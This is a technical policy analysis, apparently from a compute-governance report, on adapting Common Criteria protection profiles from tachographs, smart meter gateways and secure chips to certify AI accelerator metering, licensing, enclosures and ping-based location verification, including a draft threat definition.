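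A meter on a separate chip would have a version of the gearbox problem. Even if it authenticated the accelerator and protected the messages between them, it could still record too little if the holder found a way to run work that the accelerator did not report. Building the meter into the accelerator would remove the connection between the two chips, but the evaluation would then have to cover at least part of the accelerator.

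### What the tachograph profiles assume

The vehicle unit profile has twelve assumptions, compared with two in the secure chip profile. Most of them describe a working system of enforcement:

- Member States approve, regularly control and certify the workshops that install, calibrate and repair tachographs.
- Those workshops enter correct vehicle parameters.
- Authorities issue cards only to authorised people, can trace them, and use blacklists during security audits.
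- A driver has only one valid driver card at a time.
- Officers check tachographs regularly and at random, and these checks include security audits.
- Somebody inspects and calibrates each tachograph periodically.

An objective for the environment repeats each of these as a duty. Inspection is therefore part of the formal argument that the product is secure, and the rationale cites it against threats such as wrong calibration and fake devices. But a laboratory that evaluates a vehicle unit does not visit workshops or count roadside checks. The profile sets no interval for inspections and no minimum rate for checks, so its assumptions do not distinguish countries with weak enforcement from those with strong enforcement. A drafter who borrowed these clauses for accelerators should add numerical limits, such as the longest permitted gap between visits. The verifier could then check whether the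 limits were met, although the laboratory still could not.

Two of the assumptions are hard to reconcile with the threats. The Joint Research Centre treats the driver as a possible attacker but also assumes that drivers use their cards according to the guidance and "properly select their activity" where selection is manual. This is presumably because a sensor can detect whether the wheels are turning, but not whether the driver of a parked lorry is asleep or loading goods. The profile covers the part of the record that the hardware can measure and relies on the driver for the rest. An accelerator has the same limit, since it can count operations more easily than it can establish their purpose. A profile for a usage meter would have to specify which entries in the report are measured and which come from the holder.

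The other awkward assumption is that workshop calibration is trustworthy. The profile names no attacker who uses a workshop card, so the unit does not have to protect the PIN that a workshop types in. Yet the profile's threat of wrong calibration includes attacks through "organisational weaknesses". If a workshop takes a bribe, the safeguards are the calibration records in the unit and the officers who may read them. Data centre technicians usually work for the holder, so the assumption would carry over only if the verifier approved the people who install and repair the governance feature, and could withdraw that approval.

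### How authenticated satellite signals came in

Newer tachographs record the vehicle's position at certain points in the working day. The satellite receiver may be inside the vehicle unit or in a separate box, which has its own profile, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital Tachograph External GNSS Facility (EGF PP)*. GNSS (global navigation satellite system) is the general term for GPS, Europe's Galileo and similar systems.

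Ordinary civilian satellite signals carry no proof of origin, so a transmitter near the antenna can imitate them. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that a navigation message came from Galileo. The first edition of the profile, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital Tachograph* (2017), followed a 2016 regulation. The current edition, from 2021, takes account of later amendments, requires the receiver to implement OSNMA, and adds the authenticated messages to the data that the device must protect.

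An application note excludes that requirement from laboratory testing. Under the note, the receiver manages the authentication "entirely and autonomously", and the mechanisms for doing so are outside the scope of the profile. A laboratory evaluates the casing, the keys, the stored data and the protected channel to the vehicle unit, so a certificate gives little evidence about how the receiver would react to a forged signal.

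The threat list has the same gap. None of its six threats is a false signal arriving through the antenna. The nearest is an attacker who changes satellite data that the box is processing or storing. The vehicle unit profile has a threat about location data, but it covers data on its way from an external receiver, and a developer may treat it as not applicable if the receiver is inside the unit. Imitating the signal would be one of the first attacks to consider for a location feature on an accelerator, so a drafter could not reuse the six-threat list unchanged.

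The antenna is a further problem. An objective for the environment requires someone to connect it and place it where it can receive signals. An inspector can look at the antenna in a lorry, but in a data centre the holder would control the antenna and its cable, and could relay genuine signals from another place. OSNMA shows who created a message, but that alone does not establish where the antenna is.

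The receiver profile has a clause on tampering that is worth copying. The receiver must detect physical tampering and either report it to the vehicle unit or make it evident to a human inspector. When it detects a breach, it must also make its cryptographic keys unavailable, which leaves the vehicle unit without an authenticated source of position. The secure chip profile requires neither active detection nor notification. Someone verifying accelerators would want both, and would also want the loss of keys to have a consequence for the accelerator.

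### The smart meter gateway

A smart meter gateway collects readings from a customer's electricity, gas, water or heat meters and sends them to companies for billing. It also acts as a firewall between devices in the building and the outside network. BSI's *Protection Profile for the Gateway of a Smart Metering System* (2024) is the current profile, and its certificate is valid from 19 December 2024 to 18 December 2034. It requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 and ALC_FLR.2, but not ALC_DVS.2, the stricter check on site security that the secure chip profile adds. Devices certified against the older 2014 profile will stay in use for some time. According to BSI's *SMGW Version 2.2* (2024), a Power Plus Communications gateway was certified against that profile in November 2024, and its certificate is valid until November 2032.

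BSI describes a remote attacker and a local attacker. The remote attacker works through the outside network and may try to take over many gateways at once. The local attacker has physical or local network access, and BSI states that authorised people such as the consumer fall into this group. The local attacker may want to alter billing data, or to change the clock so that consumption appears at a cheaper time.

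The profile demands AVA_VAN.5, but BSI counts a local attack only if a layman with standard equipment can carry it out. Experts may still develop the attack and build the tools for it. BSI gives three reasons: one gateway holds little of value, consumers need easy access to their data, and the building provides basic physical protection. A physical attack also affects only one gateway at a time.

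None of this fits accelerators well. A single owner can have thousands of them in one data centre and employ experts to repeat the same physical attack in private. A gateway and a secure chip can both be certified at AVA_VAN.5, but the laboratory evaluating the gateway may ignore attacks that would count against the chip. Someone who read only the level on the certificate could easily miss this difference.

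BSI also lets the laboratory disregard drilling, cutting and milling through surfaces of the gateway that are permanently visible, because an inspection should reveal the damage. The profile supports this assumption by forbidding stickers on the casing other than the security seal, since a sticker could hide a hole. The exemption does not cover surfaces that are out of sight. Its weakness is that BSI relies on the consumer or a service technician to notice the damage, and the consumer may have caused it, in which case only the technician's visit helps.

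### What the gateway leaves to others

The electricity meter is not part of the target of evaluation. BSI wanted one strong device, the gateway, and kept the meter's security functions to a minimum. The meter encrypts its connection to the gateway and carries a seal under the rules for ordinary meters. The gateway checks that each reading is authentic and unaltered before using it. However, if a customer diverts electricity around the meter, the gateway will sign and send a genuine reading that is too low. As with the tachograph's gearbox, the profile relies on seals and the authorities that enforce them to protect the point of measurement.

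The gateway profile also assumes that the gateway administrator, who configures the device remotely, and the service technician are trustworthy and well trained. It assumes that the company installing the gateway protects it on the way to the building and, like the tachograph profile, that firmware updates are certified before release. These assumptions are reasonable because German law gives these roles to companies that are separate from the consumer. But for an accelerator, the holder's own staff would normally do all of these jobs.

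BSI states that the profile does not address the gateway's availability. It also requires a fail-safe design, so that a malfunction cannot interrupt the supply of energy. This is sensible in a home, but it means that a consumer who disables the gateway still gets electricity, which is the same gap as in the secure chip profile. The electricity supplier can send somebody to find out why the readings have stopped. A verifier without access to the building could not do this, and would need a rule that treats missing reports as a failed check.

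The gateway profile protects the device's holder better than the other profiles do. Five of its nine threats involve someone reading data without permission. The remote attackers include the companies that receive the readings, because they may try to learn more about a household than their contract requires. The gateway keeps a log that shows consumers what it has sent and under which rules. Proponents of usage metering say it could spare the chip's holder from revealing sensitive work, and a similar log would let the holder check this. The log would do the verifier little harm, since the holder could read the reports but not change them.

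### Keeping the record complete

A valid signature shows that a record is genuine, but not whether any records are missing. The three families handle this differently.

The tachograph overwrites its oldest audit records when its memory is full, although the memory must be large enough to hold the events that the regulation specifies. This works if an inspector checks the device before any incriminating records are overwritten. A holder who knew that no inspector was coming could generate harmless events until those records were gone.

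BSI is stricter about the gateway's calibration log, which records events that matter for correct measurement. When this log is full, the gateway stops operating and informs the administrator, who can export the data and restart the gateway. Log entries must remain available for three years after the end of the year in which the events occurred, usually in storage outside the gateway. The consumer log may lose entries after 15 months.

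Cash registers need protection against a shopkeeper who deletes sales after the customer has left. Since 2020, German law has required electronic registers to use a certified security module, which signs each transaction record and numbers it consecutively, so deleting a sale leaves a gap in the numbers. The module cannot detect a sale that nobody enters, so the law also requires shops to issue receipts and allows tax officials to inspect registers unannounced.

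For accelerators, consecutive numbering is the best of these methods because a verifier can check for gaps remotely. The number has to survive power loss and firmware updates, and no role available to the holder may reset it. Stopping when the log is full would also work, but only if the accelerator itself stops, not just the meter.

### What could carry over to accelerators

Several clauses do not depend on help from the local government. The tachograph's proof-of-origin clause, FCO_NRO.1, requires the unit to sign its downloads so that the recipient can verify which unit produced them. This clause would suit an accelerator's usage or location reports almost unchanged. The requirements for authentication between the parts of a system, consecutive numbering, loss of keys after tampering, and certification of firmware before installation would also transfer with little change. A laboratory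 can test all of these on a sample except firmware certification, which depends on whoever controls the updates.

Seals, approved workshops, random checks and the exemption for visible damage all depend on someone who can enter the premises and is willing to report what they find. The Chip Security Act lists on-site audits and location checks as separate mechanisms, and the Commerce Department could choose one without the other. The example of the recording devices suggests that the two should be used together. In an allied country whose government lets inspectors in, a profile could reasonably include an objective for periodic inspection and accept a less heavily protected enclosure in return. If a hostile state holds the chips, no one can carry out those inspections, and the product must withstand all the tampering that an inspector would have caught.

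Inspectors who can visit still need to know where to go. The tachograph sends encrypted and authenticated data to roadside readers, which officers use to pick out vehicles that show signs of manipulation. Accelerators could send similar data over a network, and inspectors could use gaps in numbering, tamper reports and disagreements between two measurements to choose which data centre to visit next. This would make a small number of inspections more effective, as long as some visits remained random. Otherwise a holder who had completely defeated the feature would produce perfect reports and never be inspected.

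## Choosing what to certify: a security block, the whole accelerator or a sealed enclosure

The target of evaluation can be a small part of an accelerator, the whole accelerator, or a sealed enclosure containing it. The profile's author has to choose before writing threats and requirements, because the laboratory examines only what is inside the target's boundary, and the profile can only make assumptions about anything outside it.

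If the target is only a usage meter, the accelerator is outside it, and the author has to assume that the accelerator reports all its work to the meter. If the target includes the accelerator, complete reporting becomes a requirement, and the laboratory has to look for unreported work. But a wider boundary makes certification more expensive, because the developer must document more of the design and more of its later changes can reopen the evaluation.

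### A security block inside the chip

A system on chip combines processors, memory controllers and other functions on one piece of silicon. Some include a separate block that stores keys and runs sensitive programs out of reach of the rest of the chip. Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023) covers such blocks, which have their own processor and usually their own memory. The profile's certificate, BSI-CC-PP-0117-V2-2023, is valid until 19 December 2033, according to BSI's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC), Version 1.8* (2023).

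Eurosmart built this profile on the 2014 edition of the secure chip profile and claims strict conformance to it. The new profile keeps the seven threats and the AVA_VAN.5 requirement. It adds an eighth threat, in which an attacker disturbs the block during start-up so that it runs false firmware, takes on a false identity or starts with the wrong settings. To counter this threat, FPT_INI.1 requires the block to check its configuration, start-up software and internal keys before it does anything else.

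In the introduction, Eurosmart describes a service that identifies each block and shows that its hardware and firmware are authentic, but the core functional requirements cover only storing an identifier and the start-up checks. A governance profile would also need a requirement for proving identity to a remote verifier.

The security block's isolation may be physical, logical or both. The circuits that control the block's interfaces must lie entirely inside it, and the interfaces must be simple and have a clear purpose. The block should not depend on other parts of the chip for its security. If a product's block does depend on them, the product's security target must describe the dependency and add requirements as needed.

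Eurosmart also treats the host chip as a possible route of attack, since an attacker might misuse its power management, send malformed messages or use its debug interfaces. The profile therefore adds requirements on abnormal messages and separately limits test and debug functions. Electrical noise from the host may make the block's power consumption harder to measure, but Eurosmart notes that it doesn't prevent power-analysis attacks. The same caution would apply in an accelerator, even a very noisy one.

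A well-isolated block can go into several products. Eurosmart allows a developer to reuse the block's evaluation in another host chip if the interfaces stay the same and the same sites manufacture the chip with the same process. An accelerator maker that moved to a new manufacturing process could not reuse the evaluation this way.

The evaluation doesn't cover the development of the host chip. Eurosmart classes the company that integrates the block as a user, who must follow the block's integration guidance. The laboratory examines that guidance and the developer's argument that the integration is correct. These measures protect the block from the accelerator, but they don't ensure that the accelerator carries out the block's commands. Eurosmart also excludes blocks whose parts are spread across the chip, a design that matters for licensing.

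### Memory outside the block

A security block may keep software and data in memory elsewhere on the chip or in a separate component. Eurosmart has one optional package for memory with its own protection and another for passive memory, which has none. With passive memory, the block must encrypt and authenticate everything it stores there.

Encryption and authentication don't stop an attacker from restoring an old copy of the data. Suppose a usage meter reads 400 hours in March and the holder copies its memory. By June the meter reads 2,000 hours, and the holder restores the March copy. The copy's encryption and signature are still valid because the block itself wrote that data. Eurosmart calls the missing property "freshness" and requires the block to reject an earlier version even though it was once valid. For example, the block can keep an internal counter that can only go up and store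 its value with each record.

The package for passive memory lists related threats, in which an attacker replays old commands on the connection, moves memory contents from one device to another, or fits a blank memory so that the block generates new data. A meter should therefore treat blank memory as a fault and not restart from zero. Software also needs protection against being rolled back, because an old version may have a weakness that the maker has since fixed.

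### The Dedicated Security Component profile

Device makers wanted a different profile for similar components. CCDB's *Dedicated Security Components (DSC) Essential Security Requirements* (2016), from a working group on the Common Criteria, objected that the 2014 secure chip profile focused on the maker of a separate chip rather than the maker of the device around it. It also objected that the profile was not a collaborative profile, the kind that an international group develops and that brings worldwide recognition.

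The current version of DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* is 2.1, dated 17 November 2025. The trusted platform module, which stores keys in many computers, is one such component. Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories and the American and British certification schemes contributed to the profile.

That recognition would help an American agency, which does not have to accept a foreign laboratory's high-level attack tests under Eurosmart's profile. Under either profile, the target is the security component, not the arithmetic units that a governance feature is meant to monitor.

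### The whole accelerator or server

NIAP draws a much wider boundary in its platform profile. The target is all the hardware and firmware needed to host an operating system, but not the operating system itself. It includes any graphics processing units and the management controller that updates a server's firmware. Because the arithmetic units are inside this boundary, an author could write requirements about how they behave.

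NIAP lists physical attack, including probing and fault injection, as a threat, but it assumes that the building will protect an ordinary data centre server. That assumption fails when the operator is the attacker, because the building's guards and locked doors keep inspectors out while the operator's engineers open servers undisturbed.

NIAP's stricter server use case no longer relies on the building for physical protection and adds two requirements, notification of physical attack (FPT_PHP.2) and resistance to it (FPT_PHP.3). This isn't enough for a governance feature, because seven of the profile's nine assumptions rest on one objective, that the administrator is neither careless nor hostile. Those seven include the assumptions that someone configures the server correctly, installs its updates and receives it unaltered.

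Other parts of the profile give the administrator powers that a verifier would not want the holder to have:

- NIAP defines only two roles, users and administrators, and neither is an outside verifier.
- An administrator may delete audit records, and NIAP counts the deletion as authorised.
- A server may send its records to an outside machine, but the operator's staff set up the connection.
- One optional method of updating firmware relies on a person asserting that they are physically present.

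These are reasonable features for a company that owns its servers. A governance profile with the same boundary would need a third role for the verifier, with records and settings that the administrator cannot change. It also could not treat physical presence as a sign of authority.

A boundary this wide is also expensive to evaluate thoroughly. At EAL4 the laboratory needs detailed design information, which accelerator makers usually keep secret. Under NIAP's equivalence rules, products from different vendors always need separate tests, and a new firmware version needs an analysis of whether each security function still works the same way. NIAP also assumes that makers issue updates promptly, so a certificate for the whole accelerator would need frequent maintenance.

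### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the flexHEG design in detail. A "guarantee processor" monitors how the accelerator is used, checks whether this follows agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. A "secure enclosure" surrounds the processor and the accelerator and protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor is small enough for outsiders to audit, and its makers could publish its design without revealing how the accelerator works.

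A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which Petrie and Aarne consider sufficient for checking past use. A guarantee about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects a breach and permanently disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest, for example, a conducting mesh in the walls whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it, with a battery to keep the sensors working when the power is off.

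Permanently disabling the accelerator would close a gap in the secure chip profile, where a holder can destroy the meter and keep computing. But each false alarm would destroy a working accelerator, so a profile would need to limit false alarms as well as missed attacks.

Small secure enclosures already exist for cryptographic processors, some with ratings under the American FIPS 140 standard. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a single Nvidia B200 according to Petrie and Aarne. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to carry the heat out through the wall, and any opening might let in a tool. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, or using a closed liquid loop that transfers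 its heat to a second loop at the wall.

The size of the enclosure brings further trade-offs.

| What the enclosure surrounds | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | The maker can add it early in the supply chain, and tampering probably takes advanced tools | The cooler has to work through it |
| A server tray | It can match standard dimensions, so it is quicker to design | One breach exposes several accelerators |
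| A whole rack | It needs the least adaptation to each type of accelerator | Failures are frequent and repairs would mean opening it |

The more accelerators a sealed enclosure holds, the more likely it is to need repairs. If each accelerator had a hypothetical 5% chance of failing in a year, and failures were independent, a tray of eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and a rack of 72 would have a 98% chance. Petrie and Aarne propose including spare accelerators so that the system can keep working without repairs. They expect this to be easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in Google's grids of accelerators, where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data.

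Time also constrains the choice. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that new accelerators with built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the manufacturer starts work, to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Adding the processor and enclosure to existing accelerators would be faster, but an added part may be easier for a holder to disconnect.

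### A certified part in an uncertified product

An accelerator maker could buy a certified block and put it into a chip that no laboratory has evaluated. The maker could then truthfully advertise that the accelerator contains a block certified at AVA_VAN.5, although the certificate would cover nothing outside the block.

Composite evaluation extends the coverage in stages. For a location check, it would work as follows:

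1. A laboratory evaluates the block. The block's developer writes guidance for software makers, including anything the laboratory found that the software has to handle.
2. Another company writes the location program and a security target for the block and program together, with its own threats and requirements.
3. A laboratory reuses the results for the block, checks that the program follows the guidance, and tests the combination.
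4. The certification body issues a certificate for the combination.

The second evaluation is necessary because, as with a separate secure chip, the first does not assess the program's design.

NIAP instead lets a server maker leave a Dedicated Security Component out of the server's evaluation if the component has its own evaluation under the collaborative profile. Each certificate then covers only its own product, so the verifier has to check that somebody has examined the connection between the two. This split can make evaluation harder. For example, if the server gets its random numbers from a component outside the evaluation boundary, NIAP advises against running the usual statistical tests on that source, because the server cannot enforce requirements on it. Evaluators rely on documentation about the source instead.

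For a location check, four possible certificates would cover quite different things.

| What the laboratory evaluated | What the certificate would support | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The block | The signing key is safe | Whether the location program works |
| The block and the location program | The program measures and signs correctly | Whether the accelerator is in the same place as the block |
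| The server without the block | The server's firmware is protected | Anything that depends on the block |
| The block, the program and the connection to the accelerator | The signed answer applies to this accelerator | Conditions outside the chip, such as the network |

### The bypass problem

Suppose a laboratory finds a security block to be flawless, so that nobody can extract its keys, alter its programs or restore an old count. The block sits in an accelerator and meters its work. Before each job, the accelerator's driver (the software that sends it work) reports the job's size to the block, which adds it to a signed total.

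The holder installs a driver that leaves out this message. The arithmetic units run at full speed, but the total hardly increases, and its signature is genuine. The attack requires some programming but no physical tampering. None of the eight threats in Eurosmart's profile has occurred, because nobody has read or changed the block's data or disturbed its services. The certificate is still correct, but the verifier cannot learn from it how much computing the accelerator has done.

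Under ADV_ARC.1, the Common Criteria already require the developer to explain why nobody can bypass the product's security functions. Eurosmart applies this requirement to software running on the block, which must not be able to avoid the block's protections. If the target is only the block, the requirement does not cover work that never reaches it, but if the target includes the path into the arithmetic units, the developer must show that no work can reach them unrecorded.

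A designer might add a signal from the block that switches the arithmetic units on. This defeats the altered driver, but the feature then depends on the switching circuit as much as on the block. The holder can defeat the feature by attacking whichever is easier to defeat, so a laboratory would have to attack the switching circuit as hard as it attacks the block.

The laboratory would also have to check what happens when the block sends no signal. In Eurosmart's profile, the host chip supplies the block's power and reset signal, and may supply its clock. A holder who controls the host may therefore be able to keep the block switched off. If the arithmetic units run by default, they would then run without restriction. They therefore have to be off by default, including during start-up and in every test mode.

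Another approach is to make the accelerator depend on a secret, such as a key that decrypts its firmware. Petrie and Aarne consider this for an enclosure that destroys the key when somebody tampers with it. They object that an attacker needs to obtain the decrypted firmware only once, perhaps from one of the manufacturer's employees, to unlock every device. Giving each chip a different secret would help only if the accelerator could not run on a copy taken from another chip.

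Petrie and Aarne consider an "interlock" the most robust design. This component forms the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. Because everything passes through it, the guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's reports of its own work. A device plugged in beside the main path is easier to install, but an attacker may be able to feed it false readings.

An interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation it takes to encrypt that traffic by assuming 75 operations per byte and comparing the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second that an Nvidia H100 can perform. Encrypting the links between accelerators, at 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second, comes to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

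| Where the interlock sits | Data per second | Approximate cost of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| On the links between nearby accelerators | 900 GB | 3% |
| On the connection towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits might cost less, and an interlock that only reads the traffic would avoid most of this work. A network card is the cheapest position for an interlock and is fairly easy to replace, but it gives the least control. It can read the accelerator's memory and the traffic that passes through the card, but it can block only that traffic. A holder could load data by another route and run a job that fits inside one server. The card is a true interlock only if the enclosure closes every other way in, including management and debug connections.

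With an interlock, the laboratory would not need to study the whole accelerator. It could treat the arithmetic units as unknown machinery and concentrate on every route into the enclosure. Without an enclosure, the boundary could still be much smaller than the whole chip. It would have to include:

- the security block and the governance program that runs on it;
- the path that carries signals or data between the block and the arithmetic units;
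- the circuits that admit work to those units or switch them off;
- the power, reset and start-up functions that could silence the block;
- any test or debug function that could override these parts.

The accuracy of the arithmetic and most of the networking could stay outside the certified scope. An author could build this profile on Eurosmart's, because strict conformance allows additions. The added threat might read: "The holder uses the arithmetic units while the governance function is absent, disabled or not receiving the information it needs."

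The objective that counters this threat depends on the feature. For licensing, the arithmetic units must stop when permission is missing. A meter may let them continue, but it must count all their work or show that its record is incomplete. A location check can also let them continue, as long as the verifier treats a missing response as a failed check, but the block and the arithmetic units must stay together. If the block were on a removable board, it could respond from an approved data centre after the accelerator had left the country. Putting both on the same piece of silicon would prevent this.

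## What a location verification profile would state

A profile for location verification has to describe a check that takes place mostly outside the chip. Brass and Aarne proposed the ping-based version in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in April 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The proposal adapts research on cloud storage, where customers wanted to know whether a provider had quietly moved their data to a cheaper country.

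IAPS expected the scheme to run as software on existing chips, with a few dozen servers around the world, and to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a higher estimate of under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

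### How a timed reply limits distance

The basic protocol has five steps:

1. The maker puts a unique secret key in each chip. The verifier records which key belongs to which chip and where the chip should be.
2. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before, and notes the time. This number is the challenge.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends the result back.
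4. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
5. The verifier converts the round trip into a maximum distance from the server. Other landmarks can repeat the measurement to narrow down the area.

The challenge must be new and unpredictable. Otherwise the holder could have the chip sign replies in advance and store them on a computer next to the server. Because only the chip can sign a reply, that computer can't answer a new challenge on its own. It can forward the challenge to the chip, but then it has to wait for the answer.

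Suppose the chip is *d* kilometres from the server and signals travel at *v* kilometres per millisecond. The challenge needs at least *d/v* milliseconds to reach the chip, and the reply needs at least as long to return. The round trip *R* is therefore at least 2*d/v*, which gives the bound:

*d* ≤ *v* × *R* / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a chip that replies after 8 ms is at most 1,200 km away. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit for the same reply is about 800 km.

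Routers, congestion, detours and the signing itself all make *R* longer, which loosens the bound but doesn't make it false. A single fast reply is enough to limit the distance, so a server can send many challenges and keep only the fastest reply. An anonymous technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row.

A holder can easily add delay, for instance by sending the reply on a longer route, but this only makes the chip look further away. Added delay can still fool a verifier who estimates the chip's position from typical delays. IAPS cites experiments in which it moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. A verifier who uses the delay only as an upper limit on distance avoids this error.

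The holder can also reduce the delay by renting "dark fibre", a private line without the usual congestion and detours, but the delay cannot fall below the time light needs to cover the distance.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. The check can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is in a forbidden country.

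### Choosing the speed and the cut-off

IAPS illustrates the method with a landmark in Osaka. A chip in a Tokyo data centre would have a one-way time of 4.665 ms. At fibre speed, the chip could be at most 933 km from the landmark, which makes it implausible that it is in China. A chip in Shanghai would have a one-way time of 24.24 ms and could be up to 4,848 km away, so the verifier could not rule out China and would investigate.

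The reassuring result for Tokyo assumes that the holder has no link faster than fibre. Physics only limits signals to the speed of light in a vacuum, at which 4.665 ms gives a limit of about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. To exploit this, a holder would need an almost perfectly straight radio or laser link with hardly any delay at either end, so the attack is unlikely.

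The vacuum figure also has a drawback. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought it might produce false alarms in more than half of cases, because chips that are where they are supposed to be often cannot respond fast enough over the ordinary internet.

The verifier also needs a cut-off, the longest round trip that counts as a pass, which can be set from distances on a map. If a landmark is 500 km from the nearest forbidden territory, a round trip under 5 ms rules that territory out if signals travel at fibre speed, and one under 3.3 ms rules it out even if they travel at vacuum speed. This is harder near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark there would need replies within 1 ms, assuming fibre speed. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* estimates that signing probably takes under 1 ms, but even 0.5 ms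 would use up half of that limit.

The other way is to measure how long honest replies take and set the cut-off just above the slow ones. Fewer honest chips then fail, but the extra time lets a dishonest holder hide a fibre link. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of that link as about 100 km for every millisecond between the fastest honest reply, *T*min, and the cut-off, *T*. In its simulations of an ordinary 5G connection, the gap was 39.28 ms, enough to hide a link of more than 3,900 km. A low-latency 5G service reduced it to 2.60 ms, or 260 km.

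Rajaraman and colleagues call this an estimate, not a security guarantee, because it comes from a finite sample of replies. A careful verifier would calculate both cut-offs and use the measured one only where it is stricter than the one from the map. Where honest chips can't meet the map's cut-off, the verifier needs a closer landmark or a different kind of check.

### A draft security problem definition

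The wording in the next two tables is an original draft for illustration, not text from a published profile. In this draft, the target of evaluation includes the security block, the location program and the connection between the block and the arithmetic units, but not the landmark servers or the network. The verifier is the party that values the assets.

| Entry | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Asset: identity key | The secret key with which the chip signs its replies. It must stay secret and belong to only one accelerator. |
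| Asset: reply | The signed answer to a challenge. It must be fresh, and the accelerator it names must have produced it. |
| T.Key | The holder obtains the identity key and signs replies on another computer. |
| T.Substitute | The holder presents an old reply, or one from another device, as the accelerator's current reply. |
| T.Move | The holder moves the accelerator to a forbidden place after one check and uses it before the next. |
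| T.Silence | The holder prevents the chip from replying and continues to use the accelerator. |
| P.Interval | The verifier checks every accelerator at unpredictable times and never leaves more than a stated number of hours between checks. |
| P.Silence | If an accelerator gives no acceptable reply for a stated number of hours, the verifier treats its location as unknown and investigates. |
| A.Landmark | Every landmark server is where the verifier believes it is, keeps accurate time and is outside the holder's control. |
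| A.Path | The verifier knows the fastest route available to the holder between the chip and each landmark. |

**T.Key** is the most damaging threat. Someone who holds the key can put it on a computer in Singapore and send prompt, valid replies from there for as long as the checks continue, while the accelerator runs offline in another country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that a location check needs only a device that can reliably prove its identity, but that better physical protection of the key would make the check much more trustworthy. The draft therefore calls for AVA_VAN.5. Whether a maker could meet that requirement depends on how hard it is to extract keys from real chips.

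Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying the chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. A profile for that design would have no key to protect, but its author would have to add the threat that the holder imitates the fingerprint.

**T.Substitute** matters because an accelerator usually can't run the whole protocol itself. According to the anonymous paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's main processor would handle the accelerator's network connection. That processor belongs to the holder, so it must be able to forward signed replies but not create them. The threat also covers a security block that replies after the holder has separated it from its accelerator.

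**T.Move** is the reason for P.Interval. With weekly checks, a holder could move a chip just after one check and use it abroad for most of a week before a check failed. With daily checks at random times, the holder would gain little useful work by moving it. No check works unless the chip has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives little visibility during shipping and storage, so a smuggler who diverts a chip before its first installation doesn't have to defeat anything. P.Interval should therefore start at delivery, with a deadline for the first successful check.

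**T.Silence** is hard to address because chips that have not been smuggled often fail to respond too. They break down, wait in storage as spares, or sit behind firewalls that block the challenge. The verifier needs a rule that allows for this without giving smugglers an excuse. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in place, after "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. It leaves the length of that time to the final rule. A profile would need to state the time in hours, and probably require advance reports of planned outages and sales.

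For late replies, as opposed to long silences, Rajaraman and colleagues propose setting the cut-off so that an honest chip misses it about once in a thousand checks, and flagging a chip that misses at least 9 of its last 1,000. If an honest chip's misses are independent of one another, this rule wrongly flags it about once in a million periods of 1,000 checks. But the misses may well not be independent, since a congested network can delay many replies in a row.

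### Two difficult assumptions

The landmarks covered by this assumption are an attractive target because someone who controls one can report a false time and make a distant chip look close, without touching the chip. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks near a hostile country give the most useful measurements but are the easiest for that country to reach.

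A drafter can weaken this assumption. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that allows for dishonesty by both the landmarks and the device under test, and reports how far the device could be from its claimed position. With such a protocol, the drafter could write A.Landmark to assume that no more than a stated share of the landmarks are dishonest, which is easier to believe than that all of them are honest.

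The assumption about network paths is worse, because the holder chooses part of the path. IAPS estimates that a private fibre line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. One line could carry the replies of many chips, so this would be a small expense for the owner of a large data centre, and it is unreasonable to assume that the holder won't rent one.

The verifier can avoid most of this problem by calculating the cut-off from map distances and the speed of light in a vacuum, though this would cause more false alarms or require more landmarks. A.Path would then be only the assumption that nothing travels faster than light. With any other cut-off, the profile should list a faster route as a threat.

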